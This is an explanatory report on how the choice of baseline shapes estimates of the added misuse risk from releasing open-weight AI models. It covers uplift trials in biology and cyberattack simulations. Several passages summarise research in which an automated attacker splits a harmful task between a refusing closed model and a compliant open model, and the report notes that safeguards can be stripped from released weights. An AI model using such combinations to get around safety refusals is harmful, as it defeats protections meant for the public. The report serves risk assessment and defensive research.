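# Choosing the baseline when measuring the added risk of open-weight AI models

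## What is marginal risk, and what does it need a baseline for?

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. An open-weight model, such as those in Meta's Llama series or DeepSeek's R1, is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. People can use a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, only through its developer's service, where the developer can monitor their use, restrict it or cut it off.

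Most developers who publish a model's weights withhold the training data and training code, so open-weight models are usually not open source. Some developers also attach licences that forbid certain uses. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use, through chat apps and programming interfaces, to unrestricted releases of weights, code and data. For misuse, the most important step is making the weights downloadable, because the developer then loses control of the model.

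Developers who release a model's weights usually argue that doing so adds little to what attackers can already do. This is a claim about marginal risk, the difference in risk that the release makes. Whether it holds depends on the baseline, which specifies what counts as already possible for attackers.

### Why a release cannot be recalled or monitored

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) write in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that open release has no "undo" function. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model, which stops many casual users, but people who have already downloaded the weights can keep them and pass them on. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* pointed out that Llama 3.1 405B, one of the strongest open-weight models of its time, fits on a USB stick. Developers also can't force anyone to install a corrected version,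 and attackers who rely on a flaw have good reason to keep the old one.

Monitoring fails for a related reason. People run open-weight models on their own hardware, on general cloud services, or on specialised model-hosting platforms (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, 2024). The specialised platforms know which model a customer is running, so a developer could arrange some oversight with them, but an attacker with suitable hardware can avoid that oversight entirely. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026) expect well-resourced attackers to account for most of this risk at the frontier, because the largest models now require so much computing power and skill. However, such a group can also remove a model's safeguards and republish the result for everyone else. One of the two organisations behind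 the framework, Z.AI, develops open-weight models itself, which gives the framework some weight as a view from inside the field.

An assessor who wrongly opposes releasing a model's weights can reverse that decision later, but one who wrongly approves the release cannot, because the developer has no way to recall the weights. The choice of baseline often determines whether the assessment supports release.

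### Absolute and marginal risk

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, use "absolute risk" for the total amount and "marginal risk" for a difference relative to a baseline. For a release of weights this gives:

**marginal risk = risk in the world with the release − risk in the baseline world**

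Absolute risk is the total risk after a release, and marginal risk is that figure minus the risk in a baseline world. Suppose the yearly chance of some kind of attack is 1.0% in a world without AI, 1.4% in a world with closed models, and 1.5% after an open-weight release. The absolute risk is then 1.5%, and the marginal risk is 0.5 percentage points against the no-AI baseline or 0.1 against the closed-model baseline. The subtraction is meaningful only if both figures cover the same harm, the same attackers and the same period. Marginal risk can be negative if defenders gain more from the release than attackers do.

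*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating an increase in risk as an amount of harm, not as a percentage of the baseline, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A release that doubles a tiny risk may therefore matter less than one that slightly raises a large risk.

Standard definitions also differ over what the first term contains. The *International AI Safety Report* defines marginal risk in its list of key terms as the additional risk from a model compared with a baseline such as existing non-AI technology. This covers all the risk the model adds. The report's discussion of openness instead defines it as the added risk of releasing AI openly, compared with closed models or other technologies. That definition can isolate the effect of publishing the weights by comparing the open release with the same model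 offered as a closed service.

### Six steps and two comparators

The best-known procedure for estimating marginal risk comes from Kapoor and colleagues, who adapted it from threat modelling in computer security. It has six steps:

1. Identify the threat: the kind of misuse, how it would happen, and who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Describe the existing risk, in the absence of open models.
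3. Describe the existing defences, again without open models. These may be technical, such as spam filters, or legal.
4. Assess the evidence that open models add risk, given those existing risks and defences.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against whatever is new, including with the help of open models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Steps 2 and 3 establish the baseline, which includes defences as well as attackers' tools. For example, the same spam filters screen fraudulent emails whether a person or a model wrote them. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against the six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six of the studies. They concluded that these six could not by themselves show that open models had made society less safe, but did not conclude that the studies were wrong.

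They then worked through two cases and reached opposite results. They judged the marginal risk low for automated detection of software vulnerabilities. Attackers already had mature tools for this, defenders could use the same tools to find and repair weaknesses first, and the group knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. This judgement applied to the models of early 2024 and assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. The group found considerable marginal risk, and few plausible defences, for sexual imagery of real people made without their consent. Older tools existed here too, including photo-editing software and a Telegram bot that had produced more than 100,000 such images. But users could tailor open image models to depict particular individuals, non-experts could then easily use the tailored versions, and many of the models ran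 on a phone or laptop.

They define marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase risk from intentional misuse "beyond closed foundation models or pre-existing technologies, such as web search". This definition allows two baselines, and the result can depend on which one an assessor chooses. If an open-weight model guides a novice much better than a search engine does, but no better than a closed model to which anyone can subscribe, it may add a great deal of risk compared with web search but almost none compared with the closed model. The reverse can also happen. A modest open-weight model may offer little that a patient searcher could not find, while closed models refuse the same requests. Comparing it only with closed models will then show an increase in risk that a comparison with web search would not.

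A closed model used as the baseline may not be safe either. Kapoor and colleagues wanted assessors to examine how well a closed service's safeguards work before counting them in its favor. They doubted that providers could reliably spot people misusing a model to find software vulnerabilities, since looking for flaws in software is often legitimate work.

Steps 2 and 3 exclude every open model from the baseline, which suits a judgement about open models as a class. Someone assessing a single new release still has to decide whether the baseline should include the open models already in circulation. The framework allows for other baselines, including hypothetical ones, but does not settle whether to include those models. It is also not a complete rule for deciding on a release, because it does not weigh benefits against risks and covers only threats already identified.

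### The baselines in use

Assessors have since used, or proposed, at least six baselines.

| Baseline | Tools in the baseline world | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Web search, reference works, ordinary software | What AI adds to older technology |
| Fixed past date | Whatever was available then, for example in 2023 | How much risk has changed since that date |
| Developer's previous model | The last version from the same developer | The step from one version to the next |
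| Existing open models | The most capable weights already available for download | What the new weights add to those already beyond recall |
| Closed models | Commercial services, with their refusals and monitoring | The effect of losing the developer's controls, plus any gap in ability |
| Full toolset | Search, open and closed models, software and human skill together | What one more tool adds to an attacker's best combination |

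*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) illustrates the first row. The method breaks an attack scenario into parameters and estimates each one for a world without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert judgement. Together, these estimates give the baseline risk, and the marginal risk is the increase when language models are added to the scenario. This baseline is appealing because some of the numbers can come from historical records, which don't exist for a world that already contains last month's closed models.

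The rows for open and closed models can differ because closed models have usually been ahead. Bengio, Clare and colleagues put the lead at less than a year on prominent benchmarks as of early 2026. A new open-weight model can therefore clearly outperform every earlier open one and still trail closed models, in which case only the comparison with open models shows an increase in capability. OpenAI made both comparisons for its gpt-oss models in 2025.

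The full toolset is the closest of the six to an attacker's real position, because an attacker can use several tools at once, but it is also the hardest to test. Williams and colleagues note that two models with slightly different strengths may do more harm together than either could alone, and a comparison of single models will miss this. They also list human performance as a baseline, which shows how capable a model is at a task but not what tools an attacker would have if the developer did not release the model.

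### What exists today and what would have come anyway

Except for the one fixed at a past date, each of these baselines can describe either the world on the day of release or the world as it would have developed if the developer had kept the weights private. The 2026 edition of the safety report defines marginal risk as the extent to which a release "counterfactually increases" risk, which suggests the second. On that reading, the right comparison is between two worlds at the same later date, one with the release and one without, and a before-and-after comparison only approximates it.

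Suppose a rival would have published an equally capable model three months later. The new model adds everything it can do that existing tools cannot if the baseline is what was available on release day, but mainly three months of earlier access if the baseline is what would have happened without the release. The second baseline comes closer to measuring what the decision changed, but it requires forecasting what other companies will do, and the companies making the forecast have an interest in the answer. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that developers could each behave recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to do so.

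A baseline of the tools available today can understate the risk of a release as well as overstate it. A provider can withdraw a closed model or tighten its safeguards within days, so a tool in today's baseline may be gone next year while the released weights remain. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues for this reason against comparing a new model only with other available models. It objects most strongly to developers who justify an open-weight release by pointing to their own previous one.

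### Why assessors prefer differences to totals

Older industries set limits on total risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Such limits are practical where engineers have long records of how components fail, which developers of advanced AI lack. The catastrophes that most concern these developers are also rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so an estimate of total risk would be little more than a guess.

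A difference in risk is easier to estimate than the total risk. In an uplift study, researchers give one group of people access to a model and another group only the baseline tools, then compare how well each performs a task. They can learn something from the gap without knowing how likely an attack is. But converting that gap in performance into a difference in risk requires assumptions about who would attempt an attack and what other obstacles they would face.

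Fairness is another reason to measure marginal risk. If a model only repeats what a search engine supplies, restricting it hinders legitimate users and protects nobody. The *International AI Safety Report* similarly argues that attention to marginal risk keeps interventions proportionate to the risk posed. The approach has precedents outside AI, such as a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

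By January 2025 these arguments had largely prevailed. The report described a "high-level consensus", formed since its interim edition of May 2024, that the risks of greater openness should be judged by marginal risk. It added that companies or regulators must first set a stable level of tolerable risk and compare each increase against it, because small increases could otherwise add up unnoticed. Assessors therefore still need a total, which the marginal method was supposed to make unnecessary, to limit how much added risk society will accept.

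Practice has lagged behind the principle. The same report found that most research did not evaluate the marginal risk of open models, and in November 2026 Tse and colleagues wrote that most evaluations still did not systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models. The consensus also never covered which baseline to use. Ziosi and colleagues found developers using several different ones, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, calls the matter an open question. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls the main alternatives a post-AI baseline, which moves as more dangerous models appear, and a pre-AI baseline, which stays fixed at something like the technology of 2023. The moving baseline shows how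 one developer's decision changes the risk, while the fixed one shows the total change in risk since that date, whatever its source.

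## How does the baseline change the measured risk of one model?

Some notation makes it easier to see why the same model can add a lot of risk against one baseline and almost none against another. Let K be an attacker's full toolset, from search engines to human skill. Let V(K) be the chance that an attacker with that toolset succeeds at a particular harmful task. If a developer releases a model M, the attacker's chance of success rises by:

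**V(K + M) − V(K)**

Here K + M is the old toolset with the new model added. Changing the baseline changes K, which affects both terms. V also depends on the attacker and the task, so both have to stay the same throughout a comparison.

### One model against three baselines

Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker with only web search succeeds 2% of the time. Older open-weight models raise this to 7%, and closed models raise it further to 9%. A developer then releases M.

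| Baseline toolset (invented figures) | Success without M | Success with M | What M adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2% | 8% | 6 points |
| Search and older open models | 7% | 9% | 2 points |
| Search, older open models and closed models | 9% | 10% | 1 point |

M adds 6, 2 or 1 percentage points, depending on the baseline. All three figures are correct, so a developer arguing for release could quote the 1 and a critic could quote the 6. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* says it is unclear whether the baseline should include current AI systems and, if it does, whether a company's own systems count or only those of its competitors. In this example, including all current systems lowers M's measured added risk from 6 points to 1.

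The attacker's chance of success after the release is highest, at 10%, in the row where M adds the least. The marginal risk of a release can therefore be small even when the total risk is large. How much of that total to attribute to each of several releases is a separate problem.

M adds less in the lower rows because older models already do much of what it does. Tse and colleagues use this reasoning when they write that an open model adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere. But a fuller baseline does not always give a smaller figure.

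### Substitutes and complements

Two tools are substitutes if either can replace the other, so having one makes the other less useful. They are complements if together they add more than the sum of what each adds alone. A second invented example shows how complements affect the calculation.

| Toolset (invented figures) | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Search | 2% |
| Search and a closed model | 3% |
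| Search and M | 3% |
| Search, the closed model and M | 8% |

M adds 1 point over search alone and 5 points over search plus the closed model. Using search alone as the baseline would therefore underestimate M's added risk by a factor of five for an attacker who also has the closed model. An assessor might make this mistake by assuming that comparing M with weaker tools gives the most cautious estimate.

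An assessor can tell which case applies by taking what M adds when the attacker has the other tool and subtracting what M adds when the attacker doesn't. A positive result means the two are complements, and a negative result means they are substitutes. M and the older open models in the first example are substitutes (2 − 6 = −4), while M and the closed model in the second are complements (5 − 1 = 4).

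Complements can arise when an attack has several steps. If one tool doubles the chance of completing the first step and another doubles the chance of completing the second, the two together quadruple the chance of completing both. Complements can also arise when a closed model has the skill for a task but refuses to help, while an open-weight model with its safeguards removed will help but lacks the skill. An attacker who can't get past the refusals then gets little use from either model alone.

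### Experiments that combined models

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested this second possibility in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. They paired capable closed models that usually refused harmful requests (three versions of Anthropic's Claude 3, and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3) with weaker open-weight models that usually complied. An automated attacker used both models in each pair without breaking the closed model's safeguards. To separate the effect of combining models from the effect of dividing the work, the researchers also ran each model alone, both in a single attempt and with the work divided in the same way.

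The table gives some of the results, using the better of the two control scores for each model.

| Task | Models | Open model alone | Closed model alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a deliberate security flaw | Llama 2 70B, Claude 3 Opus | 3% | 0% | 43% |
| Code with a deliberate security flaw | Mistral 7B, Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 0% | 50% |
| Code with a deliberate security flaw | Mixtral 8x7B, Claude 3 Opus | 25% | 0% | 31% |
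| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B, Claude 3 Opus | 11% | 2% | 22% |
| Explicit images in unrealistic settings | Stable Diffusion 1.5, DALL-E 3 | 2% | 0% | 30% |

The automated attacker could produce nothing without a model, so its success rate in the no-AI baseline was zero. Llama 2 70B added about 3 percentage points to that baseline on the flawed-code task, and about 43 when the baseline already included Claude 3 Opus. Mixtral added 25 points to the no-AI baseline and 31 to the one with Opus. When the researchers paired Mixtral with Haiku, the smallest Claude 3 model, the pair did no better than Mixtral alone. How strongly two models complement each other depends on the pair and the task, so an assessor can't infer it from the fact that one refuses and the other does not.

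The tasks were synthetic, and another model, GPT-4, judged whether the code worked. For choosing a baseline, it matters more that the researchers did not try very hard to jailbreak the closed models, meaning to get past their refusals with specially written prompts. A more persistent attacker might have got more out of Claude alone, which would make combining models look less valuable. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that combining models would still work against a closed model that nobody could jailbreak. They also combined the models in simple ways, and expect better methods to achieve more.

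These results are for models from 2022 to 2024, which are now far behind the frontier. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, found the same effect with newer models. They wrote 50 multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained models tended to refuse and weak open-weight models tended to get wrong. When asked directly, OpenAI's GPT-5 refused nearly all of them, so it answered only about 1% correctly. The weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored close to chance. Together, the two models scored between 45% and 51%, depending on the method. Because Qwen2.5-7B could get some answers right by guessing, the gain over using it alone is smaller than the jump from 1% suggests, but still substantial.

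The gain was larger when the closed model refused more often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 3% when asked directly to 46% in combination, while OpenAI's o3-mini, which already answered most of the questions, rose only from 78% to about 82%. Gains were more modest on a smaller set of 15 cybersecurity questions, which the closed models refused less often. On easier biology questions that the closed model did not refuse, the combination did worse than the closed model alone. This suggests that the gains came from access to knowledge the closed model would otherwise have withheld, not from the extra effort of using two models.

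In principle, an extra tool can't lower an attacker's chance of success, because the attacker can ignore it, but people and programs often use tools badly. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that models working alone often outperformed novices using them. A measured V(K) therefore reflects how well the test subjects used their tools, and a more skilled attacker could do better with the same tools.

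Brown and colleagues kept only questions that were hard for weak models and that strong models refused, about 1% of the candidates. Their results are good evidence that complementary models exist, but don't show how often models complement each other on the tasks a real attacker would face. The most recent closed model they tested, GPT-5, dates from August 2025, so the figures may not hold for today's models.

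Brown and colleagues argue that the effect could persist even as open-weight models catch up with closed ones. A closed service may run faster than anything an attacker could afford, or come with tools and private data that the attacker lacks. An open model might also know more about a subject while a closed one reasons more reliably over long tasks. These arguments are plausible, but the group did not test them.

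Rules that compare a release only with the strongest closed models can miss the risk from using models together. Tse and colleagues propose matching precautions to a release's capability relative to those models, with the most intensive testing for releases that exceed them. This makes sense when an attacker would use one model in place of the other, but a weaker model can also add to what a stronger one provides. Llama 2 70B was much weaker than Claude 3 Opus, yet it made a large difference to an attacker who had both because it did not refuse.

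M can also become more valuable to an attacker after its release. When a better closed model appears, K grows, and M may become more useful in combination with the new model. Jones and colleagues conclude that developers should keep reassessing a model for as long as it is in use. This takes a lot of work because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of models.

### Why a gap in benchmark scores is not a gap in risk

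Developers rarely measure V(K) directly and more often compare models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies usually define acceptable risk through capability thresholds, which are levels of performance that trigger particular safeguards. But a 5-point difference on a benchmark can correspond to a large difference in risk or none.

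If an attacker's existing tools already solve 95% of a test, a new model can add at most 5 percentage points, however much it would help with harder tasks. Brown and colleagues found that web searches and open-weight models without safeguards were enough to solve most existing safety tests, so a new model will appear to add little on those tests.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) judged nearly half of the 60 benchmarks they studied to be saturated, meaning that scores no longer reliably separate the best models and those models are approaching the highest score that seems achievable. Small gaps between scores may also be due to chance. By the standard formula, two models scoring around 60% on separate samples of 100 questions would have to differ by about 14 points before an assessor could rule out chance at the usual 95% level. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites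 a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting. Other leading open-weight models did about as well, and the best models came within five points of the estimated score of human experts. The 1.2-point gap is hard to interpret because the two OpenAI models may have been almost equally useful to an attacker, or the test may have failed to detect a real difference between them. The gap is also not an estimate of how much the release changed anyone's chance of carrying out an attack.

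Even an accurate measure of ability can mislead if success depends on one difficult step. Suppose an attack has five steps and fails if any step fails. The chance of completing the attack is the product of the chances of completing each step once the earlier steps are complete.

| Toolset (invented figures) | Four easier steps | Hardest step | Average across steps | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
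| Baseline | 80% each | 5% | 65% | 2% |
| Baseline and model A | 95% each | 5% | 77% | 4% |
| Baseline and model B | 80% each | 50% | 74% | 20% |

A benchmark that averages across the steps would rank models A and B in the wrong order. Model A raises the average score by 12 points and model B by 9, but A only doubles the chance that the whole attack succeeds, while B makes success ten times as likely.

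In long simulated cyberattacks, AI models can make substantial progress without completing the attack. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested seven models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. With the same computing budget, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for a model released in August 2024 to 9.8 for one released in February 2026. None of the seven finished the attack, and the best single run stopped at 22 steps. In later tests, a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. Counting only completed attacks would have hidden the steady progress across the first seven models and made the later success look like a sudden jump, while counting only steps would not have shown how likely a model was to complete the attack.

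The rest of the toolset can also change the gap between two models. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 1,148 simulated networks, each of which required breaking into three machines in turn. When the models received detailed information about the targets and their known weaknesses, the best model, Kimi-K3, succeeded in 55.7% of runs and the weakest, GPT-5.6-Luna, in 23.5%, a gap of 32 percentage points. When they received only a starting address and a goal, the figures were 15.4% and 4.5%, a gap of 11 points. In this test, an attacker who had the detailed information gained about three times as much from switching to the better model as an attacker who lacked it.

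Physical work brings further obstacles. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models were ahead of those with only the internet at 21 of 22 laboratory steps, but were no more likely to complete the core sequence of tasks.

V(K) is itself only one part of risk. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, call capability assessments an "imperfect proxy" for risk and estimate the yearly harm from a type of cyberattack from four quantities:

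**expected harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success**

A release that doubles the number of people who attempt an attack can double the expected harm, even if their chance of success stays the same. The group asked cybersecurity experts, and language models standing in for experts, to estimate how each quantity would change as AI systems reached given scores on two benchmarks. Their baseline was a world with little or no use of AI. They estimated that current AI systems raised the risk in seven of nine types of attack, and no single quantity accounted for most of the increase.

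Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures because the estimates are so uncertain. The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. Even a perfect measurement of V(K) would not resolve those larger disagreements.

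## How much do language models add for an attacker who already has web search?

Web search is the lowest realistic baseline, because anyone who can download an open-weight model can also use a search engine. To measure what a model adds, researchers usually run an uplift study in which the control group has the internet but no AI. In the notation above, they estimate V(search + M) − V(search) for one kind of person and one task. Nearly all the published trials are about biology and most tested closed models, so applying their results to an open-weight release requires judging whether the released model is as capable as the ones tested.

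### The first trials

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported an exercise in which teams of researchers role-played attackers planning a biological attack. The main comparison was between eight teams with the internet and a language model and four teams with only the internet. Each team had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per member, and experts then scored the plans for biological and operational feasibility. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.64). If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time.

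RAND, the American research organisation that ran the exercise, concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk of such an attack". The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because it had only four teams using web search alone and tested plans rather than attacks.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Some had only the internet, and others also had GPT-4. OpenAI found "at most a mild uplift" in the accuracy of answers from those with GPT-4, and the difference was not statistically significant after a correction for testing several outcomes at once.

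Both trials used models from 2023. Today's open-weight models are far more capable, so neither result is much of a guide to a release in late 2026.

### Trials since 2025

The trial by Zhang and colleagues, in which models working alone often beat the novices using them, also had a group with only web search. The 57 participants worked on eight sets of biology tasks, some lasting up to 13 hours. Those with AI access could switch between several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4. Only ten participants, none with a science background, answered the written and multiple-choice questions, and each answered some with AI and some without. The other 47 did the longer programming and design tasks.

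Two other trials took place in real laboratories. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues recruited ten staff of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done laboratory biology. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1. All ten had three days to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Hong and colleagues ran a larger trial at the research organisation Active Site, with 153 novices over eight weeks. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants with AI access could use any of the leading models available from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the summer of 2025.

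| Task | Search only | Search and models | Estimated effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written and programming tasks | about 5% correct | about 17% correct | odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Bacterial experiment, first attempt | 1 of 5 people | 3 of 5 people | too few people for a useful estimate |
| All three core virus tasks | 5 of 76 people (6.6%) | 4 of 77 people (5.2%) | risk ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
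| Growing cells only | 55.3% of people | 68.8% of people | risk ratio 1.25 (p = 0.059) |
| A typical task of this kind, pooling all five tasks in the virus trial | not applicable | not applicable | risk ratio 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

A risk ratio is the success rate with models divided by the rate without them. An odds ratio divides successes per failure instead, so it is larger than the risk ratio when models help. Zhang and colleagues describe their novices as 4.16 times more accurate with models, but dividing their 17% accuracy with models by their 5% accuracy without them gives about 3.4.

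Even if o1 made no difference in the Los Alamos trial, randomly splitting the same ten people would give the AI group a lead at least this large about a quarter of the time. Some people who failed tried again, and after these retries four of the five people with o1 had succeeded. The paper is inconsistent about the control group, implying two successes in one sentence and stating three in another.

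Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, report a larger trial run by Amazon. They asked 527 non-experts to write plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One group used a search engine, and another used an unreleased model. A third wrote plans with search on the first day and revised them with the model on the second. Experts scored the plans without knowing which tools the writers had used. The researchers counted uplift as "material" only if some score rose significantly and by at least a tenth of its scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this test, and the biological ones showed the least uplift. After Amazon added safeguards, the model no longer met the test in any area.

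This design makes the results harder to use as a measure of marginal risk. The paper describes the control group as receiving search instead of the model. If the model group had no search engine, the trial compared the two tools and did not measure what the model adds to search. Also, nobody revised a plan without the model, so any improvement on the second day includes what people would have achieved with four more hours of searching.

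According to a summary by Gupta and colleagues, Anthropic's 2025 tests found uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, but each group had only eight to ten people.

All the models named in these newer trials date from 2024 or 2025. If open-weight models still trail closed ones by less than a year, the best open-weight models have now overtaken those in the trials. One of the best is Kimi K3, which another open-weight developer, Reflection, chose as the baseline for a small planning trial in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Amazon did not name its model, so outsiders can't compare it with current open-weight models.

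### Why laboratory and written results differ

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests, computer-based tasks and laboratory work. A written test gives novices a well-formed question, often written by an expert, that they can pass straight to a model. In a laboratory, novices must notice that something has gone wrong, describe the problem to the model and judge its answer. Hong and colleagues suggest that many novices don't know enough to recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question.

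Some laboratory skills are also hard to learn from text. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and those with AI access rated it above any single model. If that difficulty were the whole explanation, better models would make little difference.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, suggests that hands-on work was less of an obstacle than it first appeared. In one task, participants had to choose the right DNA fragments from a supplied set and then assemble them. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials and only 12 of them succeeded, a rate of 21%. But many had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right fragments and the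 right method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41%.

The models in the Active Site trial often gave wrong advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks, which in theory matter most for real-world risk. A repeat of the trial with today's models, including the best open-weight ones, could therefore find a larger effect, though nobody has yet shown this.

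### What a null result can show

The Active Site trial found no significant difference in how many participants completed all three core tasks, but it does not rule out a real difference. The interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the control group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Since 6.6% of the control group succeeded, this corresponds to success rates with AI of about 2% to 17%. For these novices and models, the result is compatible with a doubling, but an increase as large as the roughly 3.4-fold one in the written and programming tasks is unlikely.

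The trial was less informative than its size suggests because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the success rate they saw in the control group, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site pointed out in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could have swung the result. Individual tasks gave more information because more people completed them. For example, participants with AI access succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average.

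Amazon's finding of no material uplift in biology also doesn't rule out a meaningful effect. An increase had to reach ten percentage points to count. Technical experts put the average chance that a model-assisted biological plan would cause mass casualties at about 2.6%. Even if the model had doubled that chance from 1.3%, the increase would have been far too small to count.

Participants' limited skill with the models is another reason for caution. Participants at Active Site had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with AI access never uploaded an image for a model to examine. On one molecular biology test in the study by Zhang and colleagues, models alone scored 49%, while novices using them scored 25%. A null result from people who use a model badly is weak evidence about a patient attacker who has learned to use it well. However, the people at Active Site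 who used the models most were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies should not rely on significance tests, because people vary too much and the groups are too small. They prefer detailed records of where and how a model helped. The reanalysis of the Active Site notebooks shows the value of such records, since no one could tell from the overall success rates that many participants had failed before the hands-on stage. But detailed observations do not measure the size of the effect, which is needed to estimate marginal risk. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) make a more modest request in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for these evaluations. They ask developers to state what a trial was and wasn't large enough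 to detect.

Larger trials are possible but slow. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to the evaluation group METR (2026). By the time such a trial ends, developers have usually released better models. METR also considers teaching novices to get the most from each new model an unsolved problem.

### Does information that is already online add risk?

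A common defence of releasing a model is that anything dangerous it can explain is already on the internet. The early trials gave this some support. One of the RAND teams said that the model "just saves time" and didn't seem to offer anything that wasn't in the literature. The news site The Decoder reported that OpenAI also described information about biological hazards as relatively easy to find without AI.

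The argument conflates the existence of information with the ability to use it. Gupta and colleagues reply that a model may reduce the time, skill and judgement a non-expert needs to turn scattered information into a coherent plan. The attacker has to find the right sources, recognise which are reliable, combine them and work out what went wrong when a step fails. Even if a developer shows that every sentence in a model's answer has a published source, they learn nothing about V(search), the chance that a particular person would have succeeded with those sources alone.

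Zhang and colleagues' results on a virology troubleshooting test show how much skill matters. Novices with only the internet scored 5%, while experts with the same internet access scored 22%, even though the experts had at most 30 minutes per question and the novices had up to 90. Novices with language models scored 28%, so on this test the models more than made up for the difference in expertise.

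The same study also contains the best evidence that models add little. In one long design task, the researchers gave every human participant the key scientific paper at the start. The search-only group scored 58% and the group with models scored 53%, which was not a significant difference. Zhang and colleagues think that providing the paper removed the need to search the literature, where the models might have helped. If so, models would give little advantage to someone who already has the right document, but most novices would first have to find it. One task with about 15 people can't show how much of the models' value comes from finding information and how much from explaining it.

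The defence that attackers already have web search is strongest when a model only retrieves facts, and when the attacker is already an expert. It is weakest for a novice who needs help with troubleshooting. Saving time can also matter, because an attacker who learns faster can make more attempts or may be less likely to give up.

### Search engines now contain AI

A search-only control group was easy to form in 2023, but search engines now place AI-written answers above their results, and many of the pages they link to are also AI-written. McCaslin and colleagues warn that this exposes the control group to AI output. Its participants may also use a chatbot outside study hours or get AI advice from people in the other group.

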